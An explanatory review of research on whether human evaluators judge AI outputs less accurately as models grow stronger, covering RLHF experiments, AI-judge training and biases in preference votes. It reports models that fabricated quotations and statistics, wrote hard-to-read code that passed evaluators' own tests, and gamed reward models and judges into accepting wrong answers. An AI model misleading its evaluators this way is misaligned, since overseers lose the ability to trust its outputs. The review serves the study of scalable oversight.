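# Do human evaluators become less accurate as AI outputs grow more sophisticated?

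## What does it mean for an evaluator to become less accurate?

In human evaluation of AI, people judge whether a system's answer is correct, which of two replies is better, or whether a program does its job. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these judgements to train their models and compare them with others. Ordinary users make similar judgements when they decide to rely on an output. As models take on harder work, it becomes less clear that people can still judge it accurately. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, the engineer and author Chip Huyen compares this to a student marking the teacher's solution. Most people can tell when a first grader's maths is wrong, but few can do so with PhD-level maths.

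Whether evaluators are getting worse depends a good deal on the measure of accuracy. The same person can label more outputs correctly than before while missing a larger share of the flawed ones.

### Who judges, and for what purpose

Human judgements have their widest effect in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, often as choices between two replies to the same prompt. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because having people rate every output would cost too much. Over many rounds, they adjust the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

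Developers want correct answers, but they collect approval from people with limited time, then train the language model on a reward model's prediction of that approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) argues that raters' weaknesses carry over at each step. If raters tend to believe confident answers, the reward model will score those answers highly, and training will push the language model towards confidence whether or not it is right.

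People also rank models. On the public website Chatbot Arena, users type a prompt, read replies from two models and pick the better one, and companies cite the resulting rankings in their advertising. Wen and colleagues point out that these votes often come from untrained, anonymous users who may spend about a minute on each. People also judge AI outputs when they accept them in everyday work, as when a programmer merges code that a model wrote or a doctor signs a note that a model drafted. Usually nobody goes back to record whether the decision was right.

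### The measures, and a worked example

To score an evaluator, a researcher needs a gold label for each output, which is a reference verdict from tests, a known answer, or experts working without a time limit. The researcher can then use four measures.

- *Evaluator accuracy* is the share of all outputs, right and wrong together, that a person labels correctly.
- The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts as right. Some papers call it the human false positive rate.
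- The *false rejection rate* is the share of right outputs that a person rejects.
- The *approval rate* is the share of all outputs that people accept, whether or not they are right. It is the only one of the four that a developer can compute without gold labels.

Let *c* be the share of a model's answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers that people accept, and *f* the share of wrong answers that they accept (the false acceptance rate). Then their accuracy is *ca* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*), and their approval rate is *ca* + (1 − *c*)*f*. Both depend on the quality of the model as well as the evaluators, which causes most of the confusion about whether evaluators have become less accurate.

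In a hypothetical example, Model A is right 60% of the time, and people accept 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Model B is right 95% of the time, and people accept 95% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers from Model A, people correctly accept 54 and correctly reject 28, for a total of 82 correct verdicts. Out of 100 from Model B, they correctly accept 90.25 and correctly reject 1.5, for a total of 91.75.

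| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers per 100 | 60 | 95 |
| False acceptance rate | 30% | 70% |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 5% |
| Evaluator accuracy | 82% | about 92% |
| Approval rate | 66% | about 94% |
| Wrong answers accepted per 100 | 12 | 3.5 |

Evaluator accuracy has risen by nearly ten points, and the number of wrong answers accepted has fallen by more than two thirds. But the false acceptance rate has more than doubled, and evaluators miss most of Model B's mistakes. They are also less accurate than someone who approves all of Model B's answers without reading them, which would give a score of 95%.

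Which figure matters depends on the purpose. A user who wants few errors in the work she accepts is better off with Model B, since under 4% of what she accepts from it is wrong, compared with 18% from Model A. This advantage disappears if each of Model B's errors does about 3.4 times as much damage, which could happen if people trust it with weightier tasks. The results are worse for someone designing a safety check, because human review removes 28 of Model A's 40 errors but only 1.5 of Model B's 5.

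In training, the important quantity is how much more often people accept a right answer than a wrong one, because that difference determines the extra reward a model gets for being right. The difference is 60 percentage points for Model A and 25 for Model B.

Greater leniency does not fully explain why people accept more of Model B's wrong answers, even though they accept more of its right answers too. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint tone in noise, separates leniency from the ability to tell two things apart. It measures that ability by converting the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers into positions on a bell curve and taking the difference. The difference is about 1.8 for Model A and 1.1 for Model B, so people are worse at telling Model B's right answers from its wrong ones.

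### What "more sophisticated" can mean

The example doesn't show why false acceptance rose. It could be because more sophisticated outputs are correct more often, because they are more persuasive whether right or wrong, or because they are longer and harder to follow. Changing one of these at a time in Model A shows how their effects differ.

Suppose Model A improves to 95% correct and people still accept 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Evaluators' accuracy rises from 82% to 89% even though the evaluators haven't changed, and approval rises to 87%. Suppose instead that the model stays at 60% correct but becomes as persuasive as Model B. Accuracy falls to 69%, and approval rises to 85%. A developer who could see only the approval rates, 87% in one case and 85% in the other, could hardly tell a large improvement in the model's correctness from none.

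Outputs that are hard to follow can raise or lower these measures. A trusting evaluator may accept them, while a cautious one may reject whatever she cannot check. If the cautious evaluator accepts, for example, half of Model A's right answers and a fifth of its wrong ones, her false acceptance rate improves from 30% to 20% but her accuracy drops to 62%.

Real models tend to change in several of these respects at once, and differences in question difficulty further complicate the comparison. A model that gets only 5% of questions wrong probably gets the hardest ones wrong, and evaluators would struggle with those whoever had written the answers. A higher false acceptance rate for the stronger model may therefore reflect the difficulty of the questions it fails. Wen and colleagues dealt with this by computing the rate only on questions that both versions of their model had answered wrongly.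 Without some such matching, a comparison cannot show whether the stronger model is more convincing or the questions it fails are harder.

### Where gold labels come from, and where they fail

All of this assumes that somebody knows which answers are right. Wen and colleagues relied on the verdicts of three to five people who had no time limit for questions about long passages of text, and on about 34 test cases per problem for programming. Huyen also recommends running the output to see whether it works wherever possible, though she notes that many tasks, such as writing a good essay, have no such test. The labels Wen and colleagues used are fairly reliable because the tasks are modest. For example, a patient reader can find the answer to a question in the passage.

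Labels are much worse for the hardest questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions across many fields, which AI companies widely use to compare their models. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for science, estimated in 2025 that about 29% of the benchmark's chemistry and biology questions had answers that were incorrect or misleading in light of published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The experts who vetted the questions spent only a few minutes on each and were not required to check the answers fully.

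Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed the whole set. They passed 668 questions as released, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain, some because experts disagreed and others because the reviewers lacked the knowledge to settle them. A repair can be to a faulty worked solution or bad notation, so fewer answers were plainly wrong than those counts might suggest.

In the most recent audit, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked faculty and graduate researchers to examine questions in their own subfields from six physics benchmarks. Of 308 faults, the experts attributed 194 to the question or its reference answer, 95 to the grading procedure and only 19 to the model. One automatic grader had given no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is equal to it.

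The experts found flaws in 13, 18 and 26 of the 100 questions taken from each of three benchmarks built on existing exercises. In three benchmarks that specialists had written from scratch, they found flaws in 86 of 202, 21 of 56 and 30 of 50 questions. The comparison is rough because, on four of the six benchmarks, the experts checked only questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, so they didn't count any flaws in the questions it passed.

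Easy benchmarks have bad labels too. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) documents ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and graders that mark "4" correct and "4.00" wrong, and an expert using its method found 16 invalid questions that an earlier revision had missed. Bad labels are probably harder to notice on difficult questions. On a research-level question, the first sign of a wrong key may be that a strong model gives a different answer. Zhai and colleagues used repeated attempts by frontier models as part of their evidence, and Ansari and colleagues used a model's failures to decide where to look. People therefore judge the strongest systems against reference verdicts that depend partly on those systems.

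Faulty answer keys also distort the measurement of evaluators, and the distortion is larger for better models. Suppose that one key in ten is faulty in the example above, so that right answers to those questions count as wrong. An evaluator who correctly accepts one of these answers is recorded as making a false acceptance. The measured false acceptance rate rises from 30% to about 38% for Model A, and from 70% to about 86% for Model B. Some of an apparent decline in evaluators' accuracy could therefore come from errors in the keys.

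Even a sound answer key covers only the final answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), PhD-level experts read 300 solutions by frontier models in mathematics, physics and chemistry without knowing how an automatic checker had rated them, and judged that 35.2% relied on a shortcut in place of proper reasoning. That figure may not hold for model answers in general, because the set was used to calibrate the checker and only one expert labelled each solution. But an evaluator who rejected one of these shortcut solutions for its reasoning would be counted as wrong if the gold label depended only on whether the final answer matched.

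### What more raters can fix

A natural remedy for unreliable judgements is to ask more people. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a Google Research post, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that capturing the full spread of opinion often takes more than ten. If the aim is only to check a model against the majority vote, adding items helps more than adding raters.

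The underlying study, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), simulated raters using a statistical model fitted to five sets of human ratings, on matters such as whether a comment is toxic. The researchers then estimated how many items and raters it takes to reliably detect that one AI model is better than another. On the toxicity data, when models were compared by accuracy, the smallest budget that gave a significant result was 2,500 ratings, and one rater per item worked best at that budget. The researchers have not checked the results against newly collected ratings.

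In this simulation, the better model is defined as one whose answers follow the same distribution as the raters' own. That is reasonable for toxicity, where people's opinions are more or less the thing being measured. But for questions with a correct answer, an error common to all the raters would count as the truth. The recommended numbers protect against random errors, such as a lapse of attention or an odd reading of the question, but not against a mistake that every rater makes.

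Suppose each wrong answer from Model A has a 30% chance of fooling any given rater, independently of the others. A majority vote of three raters accepts about 22% of the wrong answers, and a vote of eleven accepts 8%. If Model B's wrong answers have a 70% chance of fooling each rater, three raters accept 78% of them and eleven accept 92%. When an error fools more than half of raters, a larger panel is more likely to accept it.

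Shared errors of this sort are plausible. Huyen notes that people tend to favour whichever answer they see last, and adding raters would not correct this bias unless the order varied. In the RLHF experiment of Wen and colleagues, between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the training than before, so a few gullible people do not account for the effect. But the evaluators may not all have been fooled by the same outputs. A false acceptance rate of 70% could mean that every wrong answer fools 70% of people, or that 70% of wrong answers fool everybody and the rest fool nobody. In the second case, taking a vote would not change the rate. To find out which is true, an experimenter would need to have several people judge the same output and publish each person's verdict.

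## Does training on human approval teach models to pass off wrong answers?

Developers train models on human approval to make them right more often, but approval also rises if a model's wrong answers become easier to believe. Wen and colleagues call this unintended sophistry when nobody intended it, and they ran an experiment with 45 human evaluators to test whether standard training produces it. The evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the model after training. But three other researchers later found that much of the training set-up was far from standard, so the experiment is better evidence about human evaluators than about the effects of RLHF.

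### How approval can rise without correctness

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The true reward is what developers want, such as a program that works. The human reward is the judgment of a person with limited time. The proxy reward is the score used in training, which usually comes from a reward model. Training raises the proxy reward, and developers hope the true reward rises with it.

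Training on human approval might teach a model to pass off wrong answers. Model A from the previous section has an approval rate of 66%. If training raises its correctness from 60% to 70%, approval rises to 72%. Approval also rises to 72% if correctness stays at 60% but people come to accept 45% of its wrong answers instead of 30%. Training on approval rewards both changes equally and tends towards whichever is easier to reach. On questions the model cannot answer correctly, it can gain approval only by being more convincing.

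There is also a gap between the reward model and the people it stands in for, so a trick that raises the model's score may not work on a person. In one earlier case that Wen and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model to score well on an automatic measure of summary quality, and it wrote summaries that people could barely read. Anyone who looked at a few of them would have noticed the problem. Unintended sophistry is harder to notice because a reward model inherits its raters' weaknesses, so a bad answer that it scores highly has a fair chance of fooling a person too, including the developer who spot-checks the results.

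### The experiment with human evaluators

The experiment used two tasks. On QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the model chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. On APPS, a set of programming problems, a program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

The models were Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, each with 7 billion parameters. Both are tiny beside current systems and long superseded. Wen and colleagues first trained them to imitate existing answers, then used reinforcement learning with one of three proxy rewards:

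- For reading, a *task-specific* reward model, which they trained on people's verdicts about arguments over QuALITY questions.
- Also for reading, a *general* reward model, which they trained on about 39,000 votes from Chatbot Arena.
- For programming, a simple rule that rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

The researchers used a rule for programming because they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot, their evaluators had checked programs by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests each, and the rule mimics this habit. It predicted human verdicts nearly as well as another person's verdict did (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.63 between two people) and better than actual correctness did (0.49). The rule was therefore a good model of human checking, including its weaknesses.

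In the reading task, 35 evaluators from the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes per question and could see the passage. In the programming task, 10 computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model had produced an output. The researchers had hired 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, then dropped those who did badly in a training phase, including readers who blindly agreed with the model. The remaining evaluators were therefore probably less gullible than the original pool.

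Each evaluator rated their confidence that the output was right, and a rating above 50% counted as acceptance. The table compares the models before and after reinforcement learning. The evaluation error rate is 100% minus evaluator accuracy, and false acceptance covers only the questions that both versions got wrong.

| Set-up | Change in approval rate | Evaluation error rate | False acceptance rate |
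|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than chance. In reading, they also accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence. In programming, most of the increase in accepted wrong answers was at 75% confidence, perhaps because evaluators knew the problems were hard.

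The matched comparison is especially clean for reading because each question had only two options. When both versions were wrong, they had chosen the same wrong option, so the rise in false acceptance must come from the arguments. The sample was modest, though. For each task, the researchers drew 200 of the 250 questions from those that both versions got right or both got wrong, in roughly equal numbers, which leaves about 100 that both got wrong. The change in individual evaluators' error rates was statistically clear in both reading set-ups (p = 0.003) and borderline in programming (p = 0.049), which had only ten evaluators.

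Lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions, so their times can't be used to tell whether the trained model's arguments needed longer to evaluate.

### How the outputs misled people

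On the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more believable. On a question about open-access journals, for example, the starting model gave a loose, general argument. The trained model gave a quotation full of economic figures, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated, and an evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The starting model also contradicted itself, in one case arguing first for one option and then for the other. The trained model usually stuck to its choice, and its reasoning errors were harder to see.

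In programming, the trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas the starting model's typically failed the first. The trained model's programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators struggled to follow the logic and relied on testing instead. In one pair of wrong programs, the starting model's passed 58.3% of the official tests and the trained model's passed 26.8%. Evaluators could easily find the fault in the starting model's program because it was neatly divided into parts, but the trained model's program passed all the tests they wrote.

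Evaluators also tended to look for familiar mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of these. Evaluators who take the absence of common mistakes as a sign of quality will judge less accurately once training has removed those mistakes but left others.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on the true reward and repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, and false acceptance rose much less than with the proxy rewards. The arguments often read as unconvincing and left evaluators unsure, because training had not rewarded explanation. The control suggests that flaws in the proxy, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong answers more persuasive. The researchers also took the rise in correctness as a sign that their training code worked.

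They then tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified the bad programs of a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code, but on the programs from this experiment, the probe did little better than guessing. Detectors tested only on deliberately trained deception may therefore miss deception that training produces unintentionally. However, the probe may also have failed because the model wasn't being deceptive and had only become better at passing simple tests.

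### What the re-examination found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had planned to build on the experiment. They reran the reading task with the general reward model and again found that the proxy reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But they noticed that their trained models each gave one letter, either "A" or "B", about 98% of the time. The starting model that came with the published code already answered "B" 88.5% of the time, which its makers had not known.

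The researchers traced this to the length of the stories, which the training code cut off after at most 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of a typical passage. Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens at once, so some cutting was unavoidable, but far less than this. When Chandna and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare the cut stories with the originals, it judged that 86% to 88% of the cut stories no longer contained enough information to settle the question. Llama 2 could only guess on those questions and then defend its guess.

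The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, not the story. They could not check claims or quotations against the text, so their scores could reflect only how good an argument sounded. The human evaluators in the main experiment did have the story, so the reward models had much less information than the people they stood in for.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering instead of after. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%. Their prompts also described a checker that marks whether each quotation really appears in the story, which removes much of the benefit of inventing evidence.

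To find out which change mattered, they kept the new model and prompts but went back to the shortened stories and the reward model without the text. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain. They also report that reward hacking had already disappeared in this run, but they define it as rising reward together with falling accuracy. A model that became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed flat would not meet that definition, and Wen and colleagues had reported something close to this. The run therefore can't rule out unintended sophistry. The researchers also did not separate the effects of the new model and the new prompts, because each run took eight high-end processors about three days and their budget was tight.

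Chandna and colleagues examined programming less thoroughly. The training code cut off around a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. They suggest that this token limit may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read, which would explain one of the ways evaluators were misled. They did not retrain the programming model without these limits, but said they would be somewhat surprised if the limits accounted for most of the effect.

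Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed rewards were deliberate, meant to simulate poor supervision. They withheld the passage from the reward model because real people with little time can't check a long article against every answer. They said they had neither instructed the models to deceive nor rewarded deception directly. They added that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this, even if the leading laboratories have enough. They concede that the line between intended and unintended sophistry is debatable, but maintain that they showed the unintended kind.

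The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about cutting the story from the model's own input. Raters in a hurry do sometimes judge an argument without checking its sources, and a reward model trained on their verdicts would inherit that flaw. But cutting the story has nothing to do with the raters' weaknesses, and mostly prevents the model from being right. The original paper mentioned neither choice and presented the training as a standard pipeline, so a reader would reasonably have taken the results as evidence of what happens when developers train a model in the usual way.

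### What still stands

Two claims need separating here. One is that people were fooled by these outputs, and the other is that ordinary RLHF produces such outputs.

The re-examination leaves the evidence for the first claim mostly intact. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and their findings about the training don't change how evaluators responded to the outputs. On the reading task, people with the passage in front of them accepted the same wrong options far more often when they read the trained model's arguments for those options.

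The programming evidence for this claim is slightly weaker than it looks. A program counts as equally wrong whether it fails one obscure test or every test. Training rewarded programs for passing the easiest tests, so some of the trained model's wrong programs may have been closer to correct than the starting model's. An evaluator who accepted a nearly correct program would still have made a mistake, but a more forgivable one. But in the pair described above, the program that evaluators accepted was the worse of the two.

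The second claim has lost much of its support. In the reading task, the model usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward model had no way to recognise one. When both could read the story, training made the model much more accurate. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and accept that this has happened in products trained on feedback from their users. But they argue that this experiment provides little evidence about how often it happens when developers train on paid raters' judgements.

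But their corrected run can't show that the problem goes away either. A model with 72% accuracy is still wrong on 28% of questions, and nobody has shown those errors to human evaluators. Chandna and colleagues regard hacking of the reward model as a precondition for misleading people, so they expect models to mislead people little without it. But a reward model can favour both correct answers and persuasive arguments. Training would then raise both accuracy and the false acceptance rate on the remaining errors, as happened with Model B in the previous section. Settling this would require giving human evaluators the outputs from before and after the corrected training.

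The programming result is the best remaining evidence for the second claim, because the model usually had the whole problem and could have learned to solve it. But the researchers wrote its reward rule by hand to imitate evaluators, so this isn't ordinary RLHF either. They also didn't test the task-specific reward model with full stories, although it lacked the same information as the general one.

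### Training against AI judges

Since that experiment, developers have come to rely less on human ratings. For tasks without an answer key or a set of tests, they can have a language model judge each output and then train on its verdicts. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, points out that these scores are still proxies and become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. Experiments with AI judges cost much less than experiments with people, so researchers can vary the set-up and repeat it many times, but they only show what fools other models.

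Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a model answer grade-school maths problems and judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, then trained it to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. A hidden check recorded whether each final answer was correct. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%. The gap between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers shrank from 31 points to 6, so it could hardly distinguish them any more.

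After the training, judges that had played no part in it also accepted more of the wrong answers. A Gemma model accepted 92% of them, up from 76%, and a larger model from the same family as the trained one accepted 77%, up from 57%. Even a panel of three judges from different companies, which accepted an answer only if all three did, accepted 55%, up from 44%. The accepted errors were shorter on average than before and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was faulty. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the judge's tendency to overrate the answers hardly changed.

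This experiment also deliberately limited the model's accuracy. Current models solve grade-school maths easily, but this one got only 20% right because Zhou had told it to answer in a rigid format without working through the problem first. He wanted to see how the effect depends on accuracy. In the notation of the previous section, the approval rate minus the share of right answers is (1 − *c*)*f* − *c*(1 − *a*). This gap can't exceed 1 − *c*, the share of wrong answers, because only accepting wrong answers can raise the approval rate above the share of right answers. The table gives the gap after training in four of his settings.

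| Model and task | Right answers before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, maths without reasoning | 21% | 79 points | 74 points |
| 8 billion parameters, maths without reasoning | 32% | 68 points | 62 points |
| 4 billion parameters, maths with reasoning | 84% | 16 points | 9 points |
| 4 billion parameters, questions on common misconceptions | 89% | 11 points | −4 points |

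Where the model was usually right, training against the judge inflated approval only a little, or not at all. This fits the re-examination of the reading task, in which the model learned to persuade when it couldn't learn to be right. It also suggests that trouble with stronger models will come on questions at the edge of what they can do. A small gap is only partly reassuring, though. In the third row, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, and the gap was small because there were fewer wrong answers to accept.

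A judge that is naturally inaccurate can produce similar results. Zhou had a model with 1.7 billion parameters write programs, with no limit on its reasoning, and had a judge choose the best of up to 16 attempts. This involves no training, but it selects for approval in much the same way. Going from one attempt to 16 widened the gap between the judge's approval rate and the true pass rate from 20 percentage points to 59, while the share of chosen programs that passed their tests rose only from 27% to 29%. However, when Zhou repeated the maths training with a Gemma model, approval became inflated in only three of five runs.

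The judge in the maths experiment could have solved most of the problems itself, but it accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told simply to recompute the solution and check. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was given, it accepted only 1.2%. Seeing a finished answer seems to have swayed it. Answering first helps only if the judge can do the task. In the programming experiment, the smallest judge did worse when it committed to its own solution first, because its solutions were mostly wrong.

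Training can also reward persuasion directly. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models rewarded only for how far they shifted a receiver's beliefs. As training went on, they shifted beliefs further and made more things up. On a test set based on the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, a model facing a stubborn receiver went from about one fabricated claim per conversation to more than six after 100 training steps. Unlike in RLHF, the developers wanted persuasion, but fabrication turned out to be an effective way to earn the reward.

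There is also evidence that learning to give wrong answers a judge accepts carries over only slightly to new questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", rewarded by various AI judges and other graders. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model mostly memorised that answer for that one question. A judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers from the model it had trained was 34 percentage points higher than other judges' on the training questions but only 3 points higher on new ones, so about 9% of the effect carried over. A lenient judge still did some damage, because its model never learned to say "I don't know". One such model gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 for a model trained with the answer key.

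This seems to contradict Zhou, whose model fooled judges on problems it had not trained on. The most likely explanation is that the tasks left different amounts of room for persuasion. An answer that names a capital city contains no argument to improve, but a maths solution or a case for one reading of a story can be tidy and confident even when it is wrong. Yue and Vance found that the form of an answer does carry over to new questions. In all eight runs, training with a grader that favoured long answers led to longer answers on new questions. If training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing in general, it probably does so through habits of presentation like these, which work on any question.

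Models also learned judges' mistakes about whole categories of question. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. The model trained by this judge then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known, although it named nearly all of them correctly when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". Its overall accuracy and refusal rates were not unusual. A majority vote of five judges did no better, because the judges had the same doubts.

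## What do people reward when they rate AI answers?

The human evaluators in the previous section had to decide whether an answer was right, and they earned more when they judged correctly. Most people who rate AI answers instead click a thumbs-up in a chat window or pick the better of two replies, and they may mean that the answer was correct, clear, friendly or just longer. Developers still train models on these ratings and use them to rank models.

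### How votes become a ranking

Voters on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) pick the better of two replies, or choose a tie or "both are bad", and learn the models' names only after voting. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning pairwise wins into ratings. Each model gets a strength *β*, and model A beats model B with probability *σ*(*β*_A − *β*_B), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). Leaderboards usually rescale the strengths so that a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes.

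The formula doesn't include correctness, so a model can gain points from anything voters like. To find out how much of a score comes from presentation, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula, which becomes *σ*(*β*_A − *β*_B + *γ*Δ). Δ is the difference between the two answers in length or in the number of headers, bold phrases or lists, and *γ* is the weight that best fits the votes. They measured the difference in length relative to the combined length of both answers, so 20 extra tokens count for much more in a 20-token answer than in a 500-token one.

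Length had by far the largest weight of the style features. With style controlled for, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models, fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

Raters also respond to tone. In a follow-up, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, LMArena had a language model classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers did better than expected, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them.

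### Is style a bias?

The best evidence against treating the style-controlled ranking as the true one comes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on answers from 116 models, some of them from 2026. They estimated how an answer's odds of winning change when the difference between it and the other answer on a given feature increases by one standard deviation.

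| Feature | Change in odds of winning |
|---|---|
| Bold text, controlling only for other formatting | +19.0% |
| Bold text, controlling for all measured features | +11.0% |
| Length, controlling for all measured features | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary, controlling for all measured features | +16.8% |

These effects are small for any one vote. Between two otherwise equal answers, a 19% increase in the odds raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 54%. But many models have similar scores, so small effects can move them many places in the rankings. Controlling for all the measured features shifted 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On the site's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

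Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign that controlling for style brings the ranking closer to tests of ability that don't rely on votes, as it should if style were only a bias. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Controlling for formatting lowered this to 0.70, and controlling for everything lowered it to 0.64. Controlling for formatting also lowered the correlation with each of the six other benchmarks they used, although the samples were small and none of the differences was statistically clear.

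A likely reason is that better models also tend to write better-organised and more complete answers, so controlling for style also removes some of the difference in quality. Separating style from quality would take an experiment that changes the presentation and keeps the content fixed.

Bold text also mattered much less in longer conversations, raising the odds of winning by 30% when people voted after one exchange and by 7% when they voted after several. People may look past formatting once they have engaged with an answer, but those who continue a conversation may also differ from those who don't.

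### Confidence, length and citations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people read a model's answer with an explanation and judged how likely the answer was to be correct. The researchers varied the explanation's length and whether it expressed low, medium or high confidence. People trusted the answer more when the wording was more confident, which is sensible if the wording reflects how reliable the model is.

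Longer explanations also raised people's confidence, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, are long superseded, but the result concerns how people read explanations, so it may well hold for newer models.

Formal or complex language could have a similar effect. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) hypothesizes that readers take complex language as a sign of a knowledgeable writer, and so assume the content is true.

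Citations are a more worrying cue, because they are supposed to help people check answers. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on models that could search the web. Users preferred longer answers (a Bradley–Terry coefficient of 0.33) and answers with more citations (0.21). The researchers then had a language model check, in about 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Users rewarded irrelevant citations (0.27) almost as much as supporting ones (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

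Researchers voting on scientific answers behaved differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers who had access to the cited sources. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than the other was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. An answer whose citations were spread over more sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. Length made no clear difference. A second set of 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators showed the same preference for fewer but more varied citations.

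Expertise is one possible explanation. Another is that the two models in each of the 12,249 comparisons worked from the same retrieved documents, so extra citations didn't mean a model had read more. In Search Arena, models that retrieved more pages also cited more, and users may have been rewarding the better search. But that wouldn't explain why users favored irrelevant citations as much as supporting ones.

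*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) looked at individual judgements more closely, but on a very small scale. Three academics from the research team scored answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat without knowing which chatbot had written them. Two more scored the same answers and analysed the evaluators' comments. The questions were about public events in the first round, everyday problems in the second, and things that didn't exist in the third.

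The evaluators tended to treat length and the number of references as signs of quality, even when the references were irrelevant or the links didn't work. They sometimes marked an answer down for lacking details that the question hadn't asked for. In the last round, one question was about changes to a UNESCO charter on AI education that the researchers had made up. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, then listed changes anyway, and none of the three evaluators objected.

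Oliveira and colleagues conclude that people become worse at recognising errors as answers become more fluent. Their study is too small to establish this, and they report no effect sizes. They also changed the questions and the scoring form between rounds, so they can't tell whether evaluators came to rely more on surface cues because the questions were harder, the form was different or the evaluators were tired. The study does give concrete examples of how people miss errors even when they know they are looking for them.

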